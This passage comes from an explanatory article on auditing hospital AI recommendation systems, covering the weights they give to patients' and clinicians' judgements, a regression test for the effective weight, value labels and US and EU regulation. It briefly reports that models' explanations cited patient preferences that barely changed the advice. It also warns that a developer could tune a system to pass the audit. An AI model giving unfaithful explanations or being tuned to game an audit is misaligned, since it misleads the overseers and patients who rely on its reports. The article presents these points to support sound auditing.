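- the options the system excluded and the rule that excluded each one;
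- the exact version of every model, with its settings and standing instructions; and
- a dated log of changes to any of these, naming the person who approved each change.

Zhao would add a record of who chose the system's objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken. Zhao also wants developers to be able to trace each term in a formula back to what a stakeholder said.

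Model versions are easy to neglect. An audit report needs to state the exact version, the level of capability it makes claims about, and whether the model used its reasoning mode. These are the three core items of a checklist that *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes for academic papers that test AI models, and they would take about two sentences.

With these records, the auditor can first repeat the calculation for a few hundred past recommendations. She puts the saved scores into the declared formula and checks that the top option is the one the patient saw. A mismatch suggests a fault in the software or in the model that wrote the answer. But even a perfect match doesn't prove that the declared weight is in use, because the saved scores may be a model's poor predictions of what the panels would have said. To check that, she has to compare the system's choices with scores from real people.

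### The "Values In the Model" label

Hospitals could share some of this work if every system came with a label describing its values. The idea came out of the second symposium on Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE), held in Portland, Maine, in September 2025. According to the HMS Center for Bioethics, at Harvard Medical School, the participants included clinicians, lawyers, policy specialists and patient advocates. Technology companies such as Abridge, Microsoft and Palantir supported the event, so some of the sponsors may sell systems that would carry the label. The proposal appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2026 as *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*. Isaac Kohane led the paper, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

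A "Values In the Model" (VIM) label would work like a food nutrition label. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the proposal, explains that developers would fill in part of it by disclosing any viewpoint they had built in, such as training a system to recommend more procedures for a hospital that earns money from each one. Tests on a library of difficult cases would fill in the rest, showing whether the system tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment, whether it puts a patient's autonomy above preventing harm, and how much it tries to save resources. The label would separate values about money and shared resources from values about the individual patient's care.

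In one example case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses supplements. Clinicians were asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will; 47% prioritized her autonomy and 53% preventing harm, and fourteen language models were also divided.

Patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists and others would answer the cases in the library, and the label would report how closely a system agrees with each group. It could show that a system usually agrees with most insurers and disagrees with most patients. That would be very useful to a buyer, but it would not reveal the community weight. Comparing a system with each group's majority treats a 51% majority and a 95% majority alike, whereas λ applies to the scores. A hospital that wanted the label to cover its weight would have to add the declared λ, the effective weight and the margin of error.

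Nobody is ready to run the scheme. Basu reports that the RAISE statement found no organisation with the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics, and no data to fill the labels. Whoever ran it would also have to keep replacing the test cases, because widely used tests tend to end up in developers' training data.

Some data now exist. Basu offers the pilot's default profiles as a prototype. Chandak and colleagues have released ValuePrism's cases, its code and the physicians' anonymised answers, so any hospital can run the test, but any developer can also train a model on it. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models compare pairs of invented glucose records for people with type 1 diabetes. The researchers ranked the records by the models' choices and compared the rankings with two standard measures of glucose control, one of which came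 from experts. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect the medical decisions people make and those they think they should make.

None of the three existing datasets includes endorsement scores from a patient panel, so a hospital that has collected scores from both patients and clinicians already has data the label's designers lack.

### Measuring the effective weight

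The test uses the same kind of statistics as ValuePrism, but with the two groups' scores in place of ethical values.

1. Choose pairs of options that are both medically acceptable, so that the clinical minimum plays no part. Real panels must have scored both options.
2. Give each pair to the finished system, with the hospital's instructions in place and a patient who has not stated a preference. Vary which option comes first.
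3. Record which option the system recommends.
4. Subtract the second option's scores from the first's. This gives a difference in community scores (Δc) and a difference in clinicians' scores (Δd).
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the choices from the two differences:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + βc·Δc + βd·Δd

6. Calculate the effective weight:

effective weight = βc / (βc + βd)

Here p is the probability of picking the first option, and β₀ measures any tendency to pick whichever option comes first. The coefficients βc and βd measure how strongly the choices follow each group's scores.

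Suppose a system follows the weighted sum but sometimes picks the lower-scoring option, especially when the sums are close. Then βc = kλ and βd = k(1 − λ), where k increases with how reliably the system picks the higher-scoring option. Dividing βc by βc + βd in the last step cancels k and leaves λ.

In a hypothetical audit, a hospital has declared a weight of 0.50, promising the community and clinicians equal influence. The regression gives βc = 1.2 for the community's scores and βd = 4.8 for the clinicians' scores, so the community's effective weight is 1.2 / (1.2 + 4.8), or 0.20. Clinicians' scores therefore have four times as much influence on the advice as the community's.

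For example, suppose one option scores 0.80 with the community and 0.50 with clinicians, and a second scores 0.50 and 0.70. At equal weights, the first option has the higher weighted sum, 0.65 compared with 0.60. But the first option's score minus the second's is 0.30 for the community and −0.20 for clinicians, so the measured coefficients give 1.2 × 0.30 − 4.8 × 0.20 = −0.60. Taking β₀ as zero, the system therefore recommends the first option only about 35% of the time.

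### When the estimate can be trusted

Both scores have to be on the same scale. Some statistical software standardises variables automatically, which multiplies each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for the community's differences and 0.15 for the clinicians', the coefficients become 0.36 and 0.72, and the community's effective weight rises from 0.20 to 0.33 although the system has not changed. The auditor should use the raw scores, from 0 to 1, unless the declared rule rescales them, in which case she should apply the same rescaling.

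The auditor also needs some pairs where the groups agree, some where they disagree, and some where only one group has a preference. If the groups always differ by the same amount in the same direction, every value of λ produces the same choices, so the test can't distinguish them. It is nearly as bad if the groups are always exactly opposed (Δd = −Δc). The regression can then estimate only βc − βd, and coefficients of 1.2 and 4.8 fit the choices as well as 0 and 3.6.

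The gap between the estimated weight of 0.20 and the declared 0.50 could also be due to chance. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, the 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.07 to 0.33. That excludes 0.50, so the hospital has a real problem. If the standard errors were three times as large, chance might explain the gap. Getting standard errors as small as 0.5 takes a few hundred pairs when the scores typically differ by about 0.3. Asking about the same pair ten times is no substitute for more pairs, because most models give the same answer each time.

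The regression fails when the scores predict every choice perfectly, so a system that never varies needs a different calculation, in which each choice sets a limit on the weight. In the pair above, the first option has the higher weighted sum only if λ is above 0.40, so a system that picks the second must have an effective weight of 0.40 or less. If it picks the first option in another pair, where Δc is 0.45 and Δd is −0.05, its weight must also be at least 0.10. More pairs narrow the range, and if the limits contradict one another, the system is not following a weighted sum.

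Random error in a score makes its coefficient too small, which creates another difficulty for an auditor who recruits new panels to check the old scores. If the system gives the groups equal weight, the new panels have 25 clinicians and 400 patients, and the true differences are about 0.3, the clinicians' coefficient shrinks by nearly a fifth and the patients' hardly at all. The patients' effective weight then comes out at about 0.55 instead of 0.5, so clinicians look less influential than they are because their panel is small.

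The result can also mislead if the system is responding to something other than the two groups' judgements. A system that always picked the cheaper option would appear to follow clinicians if clinicians tended to endorse cheaper options. Adding the difference in cost to the regression would expose this. The auditor should also add any other differences that might drive the choices, such as how invasive each option is.

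βc / (βc + βd) estimates λ only when the declared rule is a weighted sum. If the hospital uses the lower of the two scores, or their product, the auditor should apply that rule to the same pairs and count how often the system's choice matches it.

### What the average can hide

An effective weight of 0.50 could be the average of 0.70 for patients under 65 and 0.30 for older ones. To find such differences, the auditor repeats the test on the same cases, changing only patient details such as age, sex, insurance or an unrelated diagnosis. If a subgroup has its own endorsement scores, she should use those. Small samples can create apparent differences or hide real ones. With the margins in the example above, two subgroups' weights would have to differ by about 0.19 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Zhao warns that failing to find a difference in noisy data is not evidence that the groups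 are treated equally.

Breaches of the clinical minimum need their own test, because the main test leaves out unacceptable options. The auditor gives the system cases in which the most popular option is one it must exclude, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. She should read the whole answer, because the model may still mention in its explanation a drug that the software removed from the list. There should be no breaches, but finding none in a small test proves little. As a rule of thumb, if n tests produce no breach, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. A rate of one in 100 is therefore compatible with 300 tests without a breach, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such tests. For this reason, it is also worth reading the code that applies the exclusions.

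After a model update, the auditor runs the same pairs on the old and new versions and looks at the choices that changed. Suppose 40 of 400 recommendations change, 30 towards the option clinicians prefer and 10 towards the option the community prefers. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur about twice in 1,000 times. The hospital should find out why the recommendations shifted before the new version reaches patients. Some of the pairs should be kept secret from the developer, who could otherwise tune the system to pass the audit.

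The system's explanations also need checking against its behaviour. In Basu's pilot, the models' explanations nearly always listed a stated preference as an influence on the advice, even when the advice barely changed. If the explanation for recommending a drug is that most patients prefer it, the auditor can reverse the community's scores in the system's input and run it again. If the recommendation stays the same but the explanation changes, the recommendation probably did not depend on the community's view. In a few cases the recommendation will stay the same for good reasons, such as when the clinicians' scores were far apart, so the auditor should count how often this happens across many cases.

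### Why a language model should not replace the auditors

Most of these tests produce more text than people can easily read, so a developer may want to have another language model read it. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could judge if an answer to a patient leaves out anything important, which is one thing clinicians look for.

Three models, including GPT-5 Mini, judged two sets of answers using scoring guides of varying detail. The first set was 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy, in which clinicians had marked the omissions and rated how harmful each one was. The second set came from 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

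The researchers measured how often a model acting as judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random guessing would get 0.50 and a perfect judge would get 1. The models' results ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on the first set and from 0.50 to 0.66 on the second. Worked examples made the models flag more answers as incomplete but did not make them better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

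Even when a model and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully only 24.6% of the time. In one case about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's was missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make exercise unsafe.

The HealthBench half of the study is weak evidence about clinicians, because another model, GPT-4.1, decided whether each answer met the physicians' criteria. The first set is a more direct comparison, and the judges did worse on it. Newer models might do better. The study was also about missing information rather than community weights, and it did not compare the models with patients.

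Reasons still matter in an audit because safety objections belong to clinicians and value judgements mostly to patients. A model judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason would send the case to the wrong group. If people check a sample, models can do more limited jobs, such as identifying which treatment an answer recommends, as one did in the mental health study by Flathers and colleagues. Clinicians and community members should still judge the advice itself.

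### Whether patients do better

An audit of the weight checks only whether the system uses the weight the hospital declared. A system can pass and still harm people. If a hospital in 2008 had given a high weight to patient-community judgements about ALS treatments, a system that applied that weight correctly might well have recommended lithium.

Zhao similarly argues that when a system learns a treatment policy from old medical records, a good score on past data does not show that the policy improves care. Zhao recommends introducing such systems in stages. First the system makes recommendations that nobody sees. Then a few clinicians use it, and finally a controlled trial compares it with ordinary care.

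Even if the system applies its declared weight, clinicians can override its recommendations. Suppose the groups disagree in 100 cases and the system follows the community in 50 of them. If clinicians override 20 of those 50 and none of the others, only 30 patients get the treatment the community favoured. The community then has less influence on treatment than the declared weight implies. The auditor can detect this by running the regression again on the treatments patients received, though some overrides will reflect what the patient wanted or a danger the system missed.

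For advice on anticoagulants, the hospital should count strokes, severe bleeds, deaths and people who stop taking the drug. It should also ask patients about their quality of life, how burdensome the treatment is, whether they regret their decision, and whether it matched what they cared about. The hospital needs these answers to interpret the medical results. More bleeding is a failure if patients didn't know the risk, but not necessarily if they knew it and accepted it to avoid strokes.

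A convenient measure can reward the wrong thing. Zhao's examples are length of stay, which can reward sending patients home too early, and adherence, which counts people who keep taking a drug whether or not it helps them. The community should therefore help choose the measures as well as supply the scores.

Serious outcomes are often too rare to show whether one weight is better than another. In the invented sweep for 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation, moving λ from 0.3–0.5 to 0.5–0.9 prevented two more strokes. If 5.0% of people had a stroke at the lower weight and 4.8% at the higher one, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 180,000 people in each group. No single hospital could run a trial that large, but hospitals can pool their results. Each can also track more common outcomes, such as regret or stopping treatment, which may change sooner.

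Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The hospital should separate complaints about harm from complaints that the system ignored what a patient said or never mentioned an option. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how common these problems are, since many patients won't know an AI system influenced their advice, and very ill people may not have the energy to write. Surveying a random sample of patients gives a fairer estimate.

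The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it change the weight or withdraw the system. Otherwise, whoever favours the current setting can explain away each bad result.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the closest thing to a compulsory label for predictive tools in health record software is about to disappear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the electronic health record software that hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Its HTI-1 rule made developers give users details of the predictive tools in that software, such as sepsis alerts. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the 31 required "source attributes" covered from January 2025, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed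 and how the developer would maintain it.

None of these required a developer to disclose how much weight a tool gave to patients' and clinicians' judgements. The duty also applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so it did not cover a chatbot that patients use at home.

ONC published a further rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December and removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The final rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 ONC had proposed, but it keeps the proposed cut to AI transparency. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to leave the requirements for decision-support tools unchanged,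 according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

ONC's reasons included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. At the proposal stage, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. But the people who choose or audit a system need such records, even though a busy doctor may not read 31 items about a sepsis alert during a consultation.

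The FDA's guidance on decision-support software does not ask for value weights either.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to keep technical documentation that states what the system is designed to optimise and how much its different parameters matter. A declared weight would seem to fall under that description. However, the documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess devices, and patients have no general right to see it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs and come with instructions covering their purpose, accuracy and known risks, but it does not mention the weight given to different groups' values. A developer who never chose a weight might have nothing to document, even if the system had an effective one. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force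 in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

For now, a hospital that wants to know the weight has to ask for it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises healthcare providers to review their software contracts, because many features that certification used to guarantee will now depend on those contracts. A contract for a recommendation system should require the developer to hand over the records an auditor needs and to give notice of every model update. It should also let the hospital test each new version on its own secret pairs and keep using the old version until the new one passes.
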